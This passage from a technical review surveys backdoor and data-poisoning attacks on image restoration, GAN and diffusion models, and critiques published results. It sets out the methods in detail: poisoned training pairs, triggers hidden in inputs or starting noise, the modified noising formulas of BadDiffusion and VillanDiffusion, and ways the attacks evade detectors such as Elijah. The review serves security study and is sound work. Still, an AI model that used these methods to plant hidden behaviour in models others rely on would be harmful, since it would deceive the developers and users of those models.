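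Yang and colleagues assume a data-only attacker, who publishes a poisoned dataset without knowing which network the victim will train on it. They compared six triggers on two networks, with 20% of the 11,871 training pairs poisoned. On MASA-SR, a photo filter worked best. With that trigger, outputs had an SSIM of 0.955 with the target on the main test set, while the score on ordinary images fell from 0.774 to 0.736. A colour shift failed, with an SSIM of 0.064. MASA-SR's training randomly changes the brightness, colour and contrast of its images, and a data-only attacker cannot turn that step off. Yang and colleagues think it may have prevented the network from learning the colour trigger.

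On the other network, TTSR, none of the triggers worked well. On the main test set, the SSIM between triggered outputs and the target ranged from 0.09 to 0.40, and the PSNR ranged from 13.0 to 16.3 decibels. At 13 decibels, a typical pixel is off by about 57 of the 255 brightness levels. The paper's general statement that most triggers compromised the model is therefore true only of MASA-SR.

One of the MASA-SR results also shows that a narrow test can miss damage to the main task. With a trigger that slightly warps the reference, the network scored 0.721 on ordinary images from the main test set, not far below the clean network's 0.774. On comic-book pages, it scored 0.409, compared with 0.898 for the clean network.

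A poison rate of 10% was enough to implant a backdoor in MASA-SR, although at the lower rates some triggered inputs still did not produce the target image. Higher rates made the attack more reliable but worsened the model's enlargements of untriggered images.

### Making the poisoned targets look normal

The attack on reference images is easy to detect when the attacker publishes the poisoned dataset. At a 20% poison rate, about 2,400 training pairs have the same wrong photograph as their "correct" enlargement. Anyone who opens one of these pairs sees that the small and large images show different scenes, and a program could find the pairs by shrinking each large image and comparing it with the small one. The developer would then delete the poisoned pairs before training, however well the attacker had hidden the trigger.

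Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *BadSR*, make this criticism of both *I2I Backdoor* and *BadRefSR*. It matters more for *BadRefSR*, because Jiang and colleagues assume in *I2I Backdoor* that the attacker trains the network and so doesn't need to show the training data to anyone.

Guo and colleagues' own attack changes only the training data and keeps each poisoned target close to the original large image. Neural networks represent an image as a set of features, and small changes in the pixels can change those features a lot. The attack therefore alters each original slightly so that its features come closer to those of the attacker's picture. Guo and colleagues don't know the victim's network, so they compute the changes on a substitute. A network trained on the altered images learns to add the attacker's features to the enlargement when the small image contains the trigger, which is again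 a faint added pattern.

The poisoned targets had a PSNR of 28.97 decibels relative to the originals, compared with 5.25 for the targets in *I2I Backdoor*. These scores correspond to typical pixel errors of about 9 and 139 brightness levels. Guo and colleagues describe their poisoned images as almost identical to the originals. The SSIM of 0.69 suggests a more noticeable change in fine structure, but the victim can compare the large image only with its small version.

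The disguise also limits what the attack can do. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoored networks produce an enlargement containing some features of the target picture, not the complete picture. To judge whether an attack succeeded, they trained a classifier to recognise the target, and it was correct on 92.42% of its test images. An attack therefore counts as a success in this paper if the classifier finds the target in the output, which is a weaker result than the near-perfect copies of the bug in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

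By that rule, the attack succeeded on 80.9% to 90.1% of triggered images across three test sets and five super-resolution networks with considerably different designs. The PSNR on ordinary images fell by only 0.05 to 0.19 decibels. On every test set, the attack succeeded more often against ESRGAN, which is closely related to the substitute, than against SwinIR or LIIF. But it succeeded even more often against RCAN, so it does not seem to need a victim that resembles the substitute.

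These results are for a poison rate of 10%. Guo and colleagues varied the rate on one of the networks, LIIF, whose clean version had an SSIM of 0.8216 on ordinary images:

| Poison rate | Success, selected examples | Success, random examples | SSIM on ordinary images, selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68.42% | 50.35% | 0.8185 |
| 10% | 85.73% | 80.10% | 0.8122 |
| 20% | 91.02% | 88.45% | 0.7994 |
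| 30% | 91.92% | 90.22% | 0.7642 |

The attacker selects the examples with the largest effect on the hidden task, as estimated from their gradients. This selection helps most when the attacker can poison only a few examples. Poisoning more than 20% of the examples brings almost no further success and does more damage to ordinary images. Letting the poisoned targets differ more from the originals also helped little, raising the success rate from 85.73% to at most 88.93% while the targets' PSNR fell from 28.97 to 19.83 decibels.

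Guo and colleagues also combined their disguised targets with other triggers. A plain patch had success rates of 79.7% to 89.8%, almost as high as those of their own pattern. The type of perturbation that Jiang and colleagues had found most effective reached only 68.1% to 80.1%, and it usually lowered the PSNR on ordinary images by about 1.3 decibels. It probably lost its advantage because Jiang and colleagues had computed it on the network under attack, whereas an attacker who can only poison the data has to compute it on a different network.

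### Errors in the classifier or detector that comes next

A bug in place of a photograph would alarm anyone who saw it, but many restored images go straight to a classifier or an object detector, and there the attacker can use a less obvious target. In a second set of experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained the denoiser to return the correct, noise-free photograph with another faint pattern added that makes image classifiers fail. The classifier has no backdoor, so someone inspecting it would find nothing wrong.

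The attacker does not need to know which classifier the victim uses. Jiang and colleagues computed the pattern on one classifier and tested it on three others. Between 72.5% and 85.9% of the triggered images were misclassified after denoising. On ordinary images, replacing the clean denoiser with the backdoored one lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

Part of that success might have occurred without an attack, because the classifiers correctly classified only 63% to 72% of ordinary denoised images. The paper does not report how often ordinary images would have counted as successes under the same rule.

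The pattern added for object detectors makes them report objects that are not there. This worked on 68.0% to 87.2% of triggered images, again with detectors that the attacker had not used to compute the pattern. On ordinary images, the detectors' average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, fell by up to 3.8 points, though it rose in a few cases.

Training the classifier or detector on adversarially altered images reduced the attack's success rates to between 36% and 46% for classifiers and between 45% and 60% for detectors. It also lowered performance on ordinary images by about three points.

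The attack by Guo and colleagues causes similar errors, even though they did not design their poisoned targets to fool a classifier. Images from the backdoored super-resolution networks misled classifiers in 66.9% to 78.6% of triggered cases and detectors in 62.4% to 70.2%. The networks also reduced classification accuracy on ordinary images by 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points, although their PSNR on standard test images hardly changed. A developer who checks the whole system's accuracy might therefore notice a problem that the image scores do not show, but would need a clean network for comparison.

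Some developers now protect a classifier by putting a super-resolution network in front of it. *Lite-BD* (2026) shrinks each image by a random factor and enlarges it with a pretrained network, which is meant to erase any trigger aimed at the classifier. One of its two versions uses SwinIR, a design that Guo and colleagues successfully attacked. If the downloaded copy of SwinIR had a backdoor, this cleaning step could introduce errors. The SwinIR trigger would first have to survive the random shrinking, and neither paper tests whether it would.

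### Diffusion models that edit a picture

A diffusion model can also start from a user's picture. It adds noise to the picture and then removes the noise, usually guided by a text prompt. A strength setting controls how much noise the model adds, and so how far the result can depart from the original.

In *Parasite* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the trigger is the picture that the attacker wants the model to return. The attacker hides it in the input by steganography, the practice of concealing one message inside another. This involves small changes to the input's frequency components, which describe its coarse and fine variations in brightness. The model learns to extract the hidden picture, so the attacker can choose a new output after training by hiding a different one.

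Jiang and colleagues had suggested a harmless use of their own backdoor that also involves a secret picture. The sender trains a denoiser to output the picture in response to a trigger, which the receiver uses to recover it. Each new picture requires more training, whereas Chen and colleagues' attacker only has to alter the input.

Chen and colleagues' attack depends on changing the training procedure. Normally, the model learns to predict the noise added to a training picture, and subtracting a correct prediction gives back the original. When an input contains a hidden picture, they replace the correct answer with one that makes the subtraction give the hidden picture instead. An attacker who can only change the training data can't do this, because the ordinary code always uses the noise it added as the correct answer.

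Chen and colleagues tested two image generators, Stable Diffusion v1.5 and Realistic Vision v4.0. The hidden pictures were a cartoon hat, digits, English letters and Chinese characters. The attack succeeded in 97.6% to 99.7% of cases, and a poison rate of 5% was enough. The success rate was at least 97.6% even for characters not in the training set. The FID on ordinary images changed by no more than 1.4 points and usually improved slightly, but the quality of the generated images collapsed at a poison rate of 45%.

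The paper claims that the attacker can generate any desired output, but the new outputs in its experiments were only simple line drawings of the same type as those in the training set. The attack also depends on the strength setting. The hidden picture was clear at 0.2, blended with the background at 0.4 and 0.6, and disappeared above 0.8, presumably because the added noise obscured it. A user who asks for a large change to the picture may therefore avoid the attack by accident.

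*Gungnir* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses the style of the input picture as the trigger, for example the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. This attacker also controls the training. Ordinary training on pairs of stylised and target pictures failed to create the backdoor and damaged the model. When Zhang and colleagues changed what the model had to predict, it learned the target but returned it for every input.

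They explain that heavy noise hides a picture's style, so at the noisiest steps inputs with and without the trigger look almost the same, and the model starts to treat the noise itself as the trigger. They solved this by training the hidden task only at the less noisy steps, where the style is still recognisable.

The success rate was 61.5% at a poison rate of 5%, compared with 90% to 99.5% for three earlier attacks on diffusion models. The difference is at least 28 percentage points, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as slight. They attribute it partly to the models' difficulty producing pictures in the required style. Adding a separate module to control style raised the success rate considerably.

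Innocent users can also set off a style trigger unintentionally. The backdoor sometimes responded when a user requested a picture in that style through a written prompt alone, without an input image. This makes the attack easier to activate but also more likely to be discovered by accident. Elijah and TERD, two programs designed to detect backdoors in diffusion models, missed both diffusion attacks in every test.

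### What each attacker controls

| Study | Attacker's control | Trigger | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Data and training | Faint pattern in the input | A fixed picture, or a restored image that misleads a classifier or detector |
| Yang and colleagues | Data only | Change to the reference image | A fixed photograph |
| Guo and colleagues | Data only | Faint pattern in the small image | An enlargement with features of the target |
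| Chen and colleagues | Data and training | Picture hidden in the input | The hidden picture |
| Zhang and colleagues | Data and training | Style of the input | A fixed picture |

Both data-only attacks target super-resolution networks, whose training sets already consist of pairs that an attacker can edit. Ordinary diffusion training has no such pairs to edit, so the attacks on diffusion models change the training procedure.

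Jiang and colleagues' attacker also controls the training, but their denoising attack may not need much of that control. It gives the two tasks fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which have roughly the same effect as a 10% poison rate. With these weights and the faint perturbation, triggered outputs still had an SSIM of at least 0.987 with the bug on all five denoisers. Guo and colleagues' weaker results with this type of perturbation suggest that the harder part for a data-only attacker would probably be finding a suitable trigger without access to the victim's network.

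## GANs and diffusion models with a trigger in their starting noise

The restoration and editing networks all take a picture as input, and that picture can carry a trigger. An unconditional generator takes only random noise, which the software normally draws anew for each sample, so attackers put the trigger in the noise.

### One changed number in a GAN's input

*BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020) describes its attacks as the first backdoor attacks on GANs and autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. The autoencoder trigger is a coloured square in a corner of the image, which makes the backdoored network return either one fixed picture or the input with its colours inverted. On a collection of celebrity faces, the mean squared error was 0.0036 for the inverted images and 0.0031 for ordinary ones, which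 was only 0.0004 higher than a clean autoencoder's error on ordinary images.

This resembles the poisoned pairs used on the raindrop remover, except that ordinary autoencoder training has no pairs. The training code compares each output with the input itself, so an attacker who only adds pictures to the dataset cannot make it compare the output for a stamped face with an inverted face. Salem and colleagues assume that the attacker controls training and swaps the target in some batches.

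In the GAN attack, the attacker triggers the hidden task by setting the last value in the noise vector to -100. These values normally lie within a few units of zero. The attacker trains the generator against two discriminators. One compares outputs from ordinary noise with the original images, and the other compares outputs from triggered noise with images from the attacker's target collection. Both count equally in the generator's loss.

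The backdoored GANs had an FID of 4.4 on handwritten digits, 8.7 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and 5.5 on faces. The digit score was 0.8% worse than a clean GAN's, and the other two were 1% to 2% better. Triggered outputs scored somewhat worse than a clean GAN's images of the same classes. The targets were subsets of the original datasets, such as the digits 0 to 4 or only female faces, which are easier to teach a generator than images unlike its training data. Even so, such a trigger could secretly unbalance a dataset that someone generates for training.

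### When a hidden output stays hidden

Rawat and colleagues gave the problem a general form. The attacker wants a generator $G^*$ that meets two goals:

$$G^*(Z^*) \sim P_{\text{target}} \ \text{ for } Z^* \sim P_{\text{trigger}}, \qquad G^*(Z) \sim P_{\text{data}} \ \text{ for } Z \sim P_{\text{sample}}$$

The attacker has two goals. Noise drawn from the trigger distribution must produce samples from the attacker's target distribution (target fidelity), and noise drawn in the normal way must still produce normal data (stealth).

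They then prove two conditions the trigger has to meet. First, there must be at least as many possible triggers as possible target outputs, because the generator always returns the same output for the same noise vector. Second, if the target outputs never occur in the normal data, the set of triggers must have zero probability under normal sampling. If one in a thousand normal draws were a trigger, for example, one in a thousand outputs would be the attacker's, and the outputs would no longer follow the normal distribution.

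The condition is easy to satisfy because a continuous distribution assigns zero probability to any single value, so an attacker could use one noise vector that looks ordinary. The condition does not apply when the target resembles normal data. Rawat and colleagues give the example of a generator meant to produce anonymised records that returns records containing real personal information when triggered.

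An attacker can train the generator in three ways. An attacker starting from scratch adds the fidelity loss to the usual GAN loss. An attacker with a finished generator can retrain it to copy its own earlier outputs on ordinary noise while producing the target on the trigger, or add new units and train only those. Corrupting a finished generator may not require any of its training data.

Starting from a trained model saves much computation. Rawat and colleagues point out that *BAAAN* changes the training process too extensively to allow this, especially for a generator that takes as much computation to train as StyleGAN. They report backdooring StyleGAN itself with only modest computation.

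### A second noising path

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, brought the idea to diffusion models with an attack called BadDiffusion. A diffusion model normally trains on noisy images made by the formula

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is a training image and $\epsilon$ is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every pixel. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 at the first step to about 0 at the last step, $T$, so the image fades as the noise increases. The network takes $x_t$ and the step number as input and predicts $\epsilon$. A program called a sampler uses these predictions to generate images.

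BadDiffusion adds a second path for the attacker's examples. Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO-Diffusion*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x'_0 + \big(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x'_0$ is the target image and $r$ is the trigger. At the first step, the formula gives almost exactly the target image. At the last step, it gives $r + \epsilon$, which is noise with the trigger added. Suppose a pixel has the value -0.5 in the target and 1 in the trigger. When $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ has fallen to 0.5, the pixel's average value is 0.25, and by the end it is 1.

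The network also has to learn the way back. If it predicted only $\epsilon$ on this path, the sampler would remove the noise and leave the trigger behind. The attacker therefore changes the correct answer to

$$\epsilon + \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\; r$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the factor for a single step and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these factors up to step $t$. (In their version of this formula, Aiken and colleagues define one factor with $\bar\alpha_t$ instead of $\alpha_t$, which appears to be a misprint.) With this answer, the ordinary sampler removes a little of the trigger along with the noise at every step. Someone who starts it from $r + \epsilon$ ends at the target image, while someone who starts it from $\epsilon$ gets a normal picture.

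The network can tell triggered noise from ordinary noise because a trigger changes many pixels at once. A trigger that raises 400 values by one standard deviation each moves the noise by 20 standard deviations (the square root of 400) in the trigger's direction. Ordinary noise practically never moves even half that far in that direction. The attack still strictly violates Rawat and colleagues' condition, because random noise can take any value with or without the trigger, so the two kinds of noise overlap. This overlap is negligible for a large trigger but matters when attackers make the trigger faint or small.

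An attacker does not need to train the model from scratch. Chou and colleagues report that fine-tuning a clean, finished model is enough.

### Faster samplers and more varied targets

The same team extended the method in *VillanDiffusion* (2023). BadDiffusion's correction suits the original sampler, which adds a little fresh noise at every step. Since $\alpha_t$ is close to 1, this correction is about half of $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,r$. Many faster samplers add no fresh noise and, by the same algebra, they need the full $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,r$.

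This mismatch is enough to disable the backdoor. In one set of tests, the trigger was a stop sign, the target was a picture of a hat, and 20% of the training examples were poisoned. With BadDiffusion's correction, the triggered outputs had an SSIM of about 0.006 with the hat under each of four faster samplers. With the correction from *VillanDiffusion*, the SSIM was at least 0.996. BadDiffusion's correction also failed at a 50% poison rate. At the 20% rate, the FID on ordinary samples was between 7.0 and 10.8 and differed by less than 0.4 between the two corrections, so it did not indicate whether the backdoor worked.

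*BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on diffusion models, lists what else the framework covers. It applies to conditional and unconditional models, and to score-based models, which learn which way to move a noisy image to make it more probable. The training objective is general enough to include all of these. In the notation of a later attack, the second path becomes

$$\hat x_t = a(t)\,\hat x_0 + b(t)\,\epsilon + c(t)\,\delta$$

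where $\hat x_0$ is the target and $\delta$ the trigger. The functions $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how quickly the target fades and how quickly the noise and the trigger come in. Each type of model and attack has its own choice of the three.

*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) presents an attack similar to BadDiffusion, developed at about the same time, and both teams claim to have been first. TrojDiff's path ends at weakened noise blended with the trigger, which can be a whole picture, such as Hello Kitty, or a small patch. BadDiffusion's path ends at full-strength noise plus the trigger, and the survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) identifies the end point as the key difference between the two attacks. TrojDiff also gives the trigger its own schedule, whereas BadDiffusion reuses the model's existing noise schedule.

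TrojDiff also gives the attacker a wider choice of targets. The attacker can make the model return varied images of one class it already generates, varied images of a class outside its training data, or one fixed picture, such as Mickey Mouse. The success rate reached 96.9% on celebrity faces for a familiar class and was always above 98% for a class outside the training data. For a fixed picture, the mean squared error was as low as about 0.0001. Chen, Song and Li report almost no loss of quality on ordinary samples.

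These figures depend on the strong assumption that the attacker controls the generation code as well as the starting noise. TrojDiff still trains the model to predict plain $\epsilon$ on the second path, so a modified sampler has to subtract the trigger during generation. With BadDiffusion, the victim's own sampler can produce the target if that sampler is the type the attacker planned for.

### Why poisoned data alone is not enough

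All of these diffusion attacks change the training procedure, although people often describe them as data poisoning. An attacker who only supplies images can add the hat to the dataset, but the victim's code will add noise to it in the usual way. The hat then appears in a small share of outputs for every user, as in plain GAN poisoning. To connect the hat with $r$, someone has to change the formula that adds the noise and, for BadDiffusion, also the network's prediction target.

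The papers' wording adds to the confusion between poisoning the data and controlling the training. Chen, Song and Li motivate *TrojDiff* with the danger of training data collected from open sources, but the attacker they define controls the training. *BackdoorDM* says more precisely that BadDiffusion alters both the data and the noising steps. *Invisible Threats in the Data* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also uses the term "data poisoning" for an attack on deep generative models, with a trigger that people cannot see. An invisible trigger makes poisoned pictures harder to notice, but it does not by itself make ordinary training code learn a backdoor in the starting noise.

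The poison rate also has a slightly different meaning here. It is the share of training examples that the attacker's code sends along the second path. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that attackers keep this share small so that the model still generates ordinary images well.

### A trigger fitted to the model

Before 2026, attackers usually chose a trigger and then trained the model to respond to it. In *TooBad*, Truong and Le (2026) instead look for a trigger that already pushes the clean model towards the target. They freeze the model, add a candidate trigger to the starting noise and let the model partly denoise it. They compare the result with the target image at the same noise level, then adjust the trigger to reduce the difference. Jiang and colleagues had used a similar idea on denoisers.

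The attacker then fine-tunes the model with the second noising path from *VillanDiffusion*. Truong and Le compared the result with *VillanDiffusion* itself and with UIBDiffusion, whose faint trigger comes from an image classifier. All three had the same hat as the target and CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data:

| Poison rate | Success, VillanDiffusion | Success, UIBDiffusion | Success, TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
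| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

At a poison rate of 1%, TooBad succeeds almost as often as VillanDiffusion at 10%, which supports the claim of a tenfold improvement. Its copies of the hat are less exact, though, with an SSIM of 0.909 compared with VillanDiffusion's 0.986. VillanDiffusion has the higher SSIM even when both use a rate of 10%, although the paper states that TooBad is better on every measure.

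TooBad also trains faster, needing three to five passes through the data to approach a 100% success rate, compared with 30 to 50 or more for the older attacks. Finding the trigger took about five minutes, and 50 passes of fine-tuning took about two hours. Score-based models remain harder to backdoor. TooBad succeeded on them 69% of the time at a poison rate of 25%. At a rate of 50%, it succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 70% for VillanDiffusion.

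Truong and Le's attacker fine-tunes the model, changes the noising formula and publishes the result, so they can poison as many examples as they like, and the victim never sees them. Truong and Le argue for a low poison rate on the grounds that attackers can usually poison only a small part of the data, but a low rate would help a data-only attacker most. For their own attacker, it shortens training and does less damage to the ordinary images, for which they report better FID scores than for either older attack. They also report that three methods of reconstructing the trigger failed to detect any of their backdoored models.

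Those methods miss the trigger mainly because it is so faint that triggered noise overlaps with ordinary noise. TooBad limits the trigger to changing at most 20% of the noise values, each by no more than 0.15 standard deviations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the trigger can move the noise by at most about 3.7 standard deviations. At that distance, no rule can recognise 99% of triggered noise without also accepting about 8% of ordinary noise. If the triggers in the comparison kept to these limits and succeeded 99% of the time, the hat would also appear in roughly 8% of ordinary samples. A user who generated a few dozen images would probably see the hat at least once.

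### Access to the starting noise

Aiken and colleagues argue that attacks of this kind have little practical value because an outsider cannot put a trigger into the starting noise. The victim downloads the attacker's published model and runs it on their own machine, where the software draws the noise. The victim will therefore never see the target, however well hidden or reliable the attack is.

The objection is strong, but Rawat and colleagues had already described some exceptions. An insider at the victim's company might control the input. An outsider might know or guess the seed, the number that determines the sequence of "random" values a program will draw. The attacker can make this more likely by publishing the model with sample code that sets the seed, as StyleGAN's sample code does. Anyone who runs the code unchanged then draws a noise vector that the attacker knew in advance and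 could have used as the trigger. If so, the trigger is certain to occur in that program, even though it has zero probability under truly random sampling.

They also argue that a backdoor can do harm even if nobody ever triggers it. A company that learned its generator could produce illegal pictures would probably shut it down. The company might then have to withdraw its other products unless it could prove that no such picture had entered their training data. This harm is plausible, but it depends on someone discovering the backdoor or the attacker revealing it.

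### A backdoor that ordinary noise sets off

Aiken and colleagues describe an attack that needs no trigger at generation time. The attacker publishes a diffusion model that produces images of a requested class, such as a type of traffic sign, and the victim uses it to make extra training images for a classifier. In a certain share of cases, ordinary noise sets off the backdoor and the model returns a poisoned image. After the classifier trains on these images, the attacker can fool it with the right pattern.

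During training, the attacker's code adds a small pattern to the noise over a limited range of steps. For one chosen class, it also replaces the target output in those steps with a poisoned image. The other classes train with the same pattern but keep their normal outputs, like the negative pairs that taught the raindrop remover when not to act. Nobody has to add the pattern when the model is in use, presumably because ordinary noise sometimes resembles it closely enough. Patterns in the early or middle steps of generation worked, but those near the end largely failed.

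The poisoned images contain a magenta square, which made them easy to count automatically. In the same-class version of the attack, the square appears on some images of the requested class, so their labels remain correct. In the all-to-one version, the model returns an image of some other class with the square on it. The team tested both on CIFAR-10, on German traffic signs and on CALISA, their own collection of Canadian and American signs. In each cell below, the first figure is for the original sampler and the second for a faster one:

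| Images and attack | Poisoned share of the chosen class, from ordinary noise | Classifier fooled by the square |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, same-class | 8.8%, 10.2% | 96.5%, 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 15.0%, 11.7% | 95.0%, 69.4% |
| German signs, same-class | 11.5%, 10.9% | 28.4%, 17.6% |
| German signs, all-to-one | 6.2%, 7.8% | 98.5%, 79.0% |
| CALISA, same-class | 11.7%, 13.3% | 64.4%, 28.6% |
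| CALISA, all-to-one | 18.4%, 14.8% | 86.9%, 96.5% |

The classifiers' accuracy on clean images fell by less than five percentage points in every case, and usually by less than two. The generators' FID mostly changed little with the two samplers in the table, but it rose by about six points on German signs with some other fast samplers. The paper's description of the effect as negligible in all cases is therefore too generous.

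The all-to-one attack works better on traffic signs, but its images are mislabelled, so someone who asks for stop signs and gets a different sign with a magenta square on it has an obvious reason to be suspicious. The same-class attack avoids this problem but succeeds much less often on signs. The team also tried to make classifiers confuse only one class with another, but concluded that this did not yet work because the classifiers also responded to the square on unrelated classes.

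Aiken and colleagues say that the attacker determines how often the backdoor fires, but this control appears to be only rough. In one experiment on German signs, a pattern four pixels wide fired on about 15% of ordinary samples, and one eight pixels wide on about 1%. But in the attempt to confuse one class with another, the same settings gave rates of 28.5% on CIFAR-10 and 2.7% on CALISA.

The one defence tested, Elijah, uses trigger inversion to search for an input pattern that sets off the backdoor. An inversion counted as a success if the recovered pattern produced poisoned images more often than ordinary noise did. At its normal setting, Elijah succeeded in 0 of 15 attempts on CIFAR-10, 15 of 15 on German signs and 12 of 15 on CALISA. A different setting raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 6 of 15. At the normal setting, the successful patterns raised the rate of poisoned images by about 21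 percentage points on German signs and 13 on CALISA.

Aiken and colleagues nevertheless consider the defence impractical, because the defender does not know which class to examine. Each attempt covers one class and requires the defender to inspect 512 generated images. Five attempts on each of the 43 German sign classes would produce about 110,000 images.

A defender may not need to reconstruct the trigger, though. Since ordinary noise sets off this backdoor, the defender can find it by generating images of each class and looking at them. At a rate of 15%, a batch of 20 images from the affected class contains three poisoned ones on average. Even at 2.7%, 110 images give a 95% chance of including at least one. A subtler mark than a magenta square would be harder to spot, but the attacker can no longer rely on the backdoor staying inactive during tests.

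### Triggers passed on through generated images

In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) had already used a simpler method to pass a backdoor to a classifier through generated images. When a user asks for one particular class, their poisoned generator tends to add a faint pattern to a correct picture of that class, without any trigger in its noise or prompt. A classifier trained on these pictures associates the pattern with the class, and later assigns that class to any image containing the pattern.

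To create such a generator from scratch, Lu and colleagues add the pattern to training images of the chosen class and train with the ordinary diffusion loss. Their attacker publishes the finished generator, but this version does not require control of the training. If someone could alter the same images in a victim's dataset, the victim's own code would train on the same examples. No second noising path is needed because the hidden behaviour is tied to a class label already in the data.

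The data-only attacker would have to alter a lot of images, however. The team put the pattern on either all or half of the images in one of CIFAR-10's ten equal classes, which is 10% or 5% of the dataset. They then trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated images. The table shows how often the pattern fooled the classifier, for four published triggers:

| Trigger | All images of the class poisoned | Half poisoned |
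|---|---|---|
| SIG | 99.6% | 76.3% |
| LC | 72.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 63.3% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 75.0% | 63.5% |

SIG, a simple regular pattern, survived the generator best. Putting Narcissus and COMBAT directly into the classifier's training data gave success rates of about 98% to 99% at the matching full rate, so these more detailed patterns lost much of their effect in the generator. When only half the images carried a pattern, the generator reproduced it less consistently. The FID stayed between 9.0 and 9.5, compared with 9.03 for a clean generator, and the classifiers were about as accurate on clean images as those trained with a clean generator's images.

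Most users would fine-tune a large model instead of training one from scratch, but the simple method failed when Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on golf-ball images containing the COMBAT pattern. The attack fooled the resulting classifier only 2.5% of the time, and the generator's FID was 79.2, high enough to be conspicuous. The pattern also leaked into images of other classes. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of each image, which loses fine detail, and its denoising tends to smooth away what remains.

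The team redesigned the pattern to survive blurring, added loss terms that keep poisoned and clean images apart, and trained on the other classes to stop the leak. Together these changes raised the success rate to 46.5% and lowered the FID to 24.8. SIG reached 63.7% with the new training method. In both cases, the pattern in the test images was stronger than the one used to poison the generator, which probably helped. An attacker who controls only the data could redesign the pattern but couldn't add the new loss terms, which require changing the training.

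## Text-to-image models poisoned through captioned pictures

A text-to-image model also starts from random noise, but its user supplies a written prompt, which an attacker can alter much more easily than the noise. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) mentions online tools that offer to improve a prompt by replacing words or adding keywords. A malicious tool of this kind could insert a trigger without the user noticing.

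The training data also suit an attacker who can change only the data, because each example pairs a picture with a caption. The attacker can alter either one, much as Ding and colleagues altered both photographs in the raindrop remover's pairs, and the victim's own code then trains on the false pair. The early attacks on diffusion models, however, also changed the training objective. *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested how much damage poisoned data could do alone.

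### Stamped pictures with false captions

Pan and colleagues applied the BadNets method to captioned pictures. They chose a target class, such as garbage trucks, then put the same stamp on some pictures of other things and captioned each one "A photo of a garbage truck". The pictures of real garbage trucks kept their correct captions and had no stamp. The researchers trained the model with the ordinary diffusion loss and generated images with the ordinary sampler.

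The team ran this test on Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, with ten classes from ImageNet and fifteen from Caltech-256, both photo collections. They also trained a smaller diffusion model on CIFAR-10.

They call the stamp a trigger, because it would be one for a classifier trained on the same pictures. In the generator, however, the stamp appears in the output, and the input that produces it is an ordinary request for a garbage truck. With 10% of the ImageNet pictures poisoned, the team generated 1,000 images from that request and sorted them with a separately trained classifier:

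| Generated picture | With the stamp | Without the stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Something other than a garbage truck | 54% | 0.5% |
| A garbage truck | 19.4% | 26.1% |

The poisoned model therefore produces two kinds of corrupted output. Some pictures show the wrong object with a stamp on it, like the falsely captioned pictures in the training data. Others show an actual garbage truck with a stamp, a combination that never occurred in the training data.

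Prompts for other classes still worked normally. On the ImageNet classes, the FID was 22.88 with one stamp and 22.94 with another, compared with 22.91 for a clean model. The largest change on any dataset was an improvement, from 46.49 to 44.26 on the Caltech pictures. But anyone who asks for a garbage truck has about a 74% chance of getting a corrupted picture on the first try, so this attack is much easier to notice than a backdoor with a secret trigger.

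### Why the stamp spreads

The stamp was on 10% of the training pictures and on 73.4% of the generated ones. Pan and colleagues call this increase trigger amplification. Comparing those two figures overstates the increase, because all the stamped pictures had the same caption. If the ten classes are about equally large, real garbage trucks make up 10% of the dataset and stamped pictures another 10%, so about half of the pictures captioned as garbage trucks had the stamp. In their main comparison, the team uses this share as the baseline.

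By this estimate, the stamp became about one and a half times as common. Nearly all of the increase came from stamps on images that correctly showed garbage trucks. The share of wrong objects was 54%, only slightly above the half expected from the captions.

A likely cause is guidance, a standard technique for making a picture follow its prompt more closely. At each step, the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

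$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

$z_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, and $s$ is the guidance weight. With $s = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A larger $s$ emphasises whatever distinguishes pictures with this caption from pictures in general. The stamp is on about half of the pictures captioned as garbage trucks but only a tenth of the dataset, so guidance should exaggerate the stamp along with the wheels and the hopper. Pan and colleagues did find that a higher guidance weight increased trigger amplification, especially at higher poison rates.

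### A change at a poison rate of about 5%

Amplification occurred at every poison rate, but the type of corrupted output changed. At 1%, most stamped outputs correctly showed garbage trucks, while at 10%, most showed the wrong object. Pan and colleagues call this change a phase transition and place it at about 5%.

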